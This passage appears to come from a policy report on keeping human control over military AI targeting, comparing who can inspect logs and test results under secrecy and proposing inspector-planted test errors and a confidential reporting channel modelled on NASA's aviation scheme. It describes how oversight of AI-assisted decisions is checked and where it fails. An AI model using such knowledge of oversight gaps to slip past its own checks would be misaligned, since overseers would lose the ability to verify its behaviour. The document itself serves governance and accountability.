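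### Which checkers can see the evidence

Each way of enforcing human control depends on someone outside the operation getting hold of the logs and test results.

| Tool | What the checker can see in civilian use | How secrecy weakens it in military use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator audits | Logs, test files and staff, on demand | Civilian regulators have no access, and outside auditors depend on the ministry's cooperation |
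| Incident reporting | Only errors that someone noticed | Reports stay classified, so other forces and the public cannot learn from them |
| Inspectors general | An agency's internal records and staff | They can see secret files but often cannot publish what they find |
| Parliamentary review | What ministers and officials hand over | A few members with clearance see the evidence and cannot discuss it |
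| Private suits | Whatever a court orders the other side to disclose | Governments can withhold state secrets, and many courts refuse claims arising from combat |

In civilian life, regulators' audits are the best routine check because an inspector can plant errors before anyone has suffered harm. Incident reports miss wrong refusals that nobody notices. Complaints miss cases too. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not object because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences. Private lawsuits can uncover the most, as the 3,700 documents show, but they come late and need someone who knows that a machine was involved.

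In the military case, an inspector general is probably best placed to check control in use, because secrecy restricts what inspectors can publish more than what they can see. The inspector could plant the test sites, examine the logs and publish only the number of units that passed. The weakness is the inspector's independence, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, in January 2025. A legislature can partly guard against this by requiring the test results to go to its defence committee at the same time. The proposed US repository of failures and near misses would give both the inspector and the committee more to examine.

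Confidential reports can capture what logs omit, such as an order to clear the queue before dawn. Civil aviation has a working model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days.

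A military version would need a security-cleared body outside the chain of command. Reviewers could tell it that they had approved sites without looking, or that the planted errors were easy to recognise. It could warn other units and publish the kinds of problems reported without naming a system or an operation. Because the reports would be voluntary, they could not show how often reviewers fail. They also could not be used to punish anyone, or people would stop sending them. In a targeting cell of 20 people, a commander might guess who had written a report, so the body would have to hold reports back until it could combine them with similar ones from other units.
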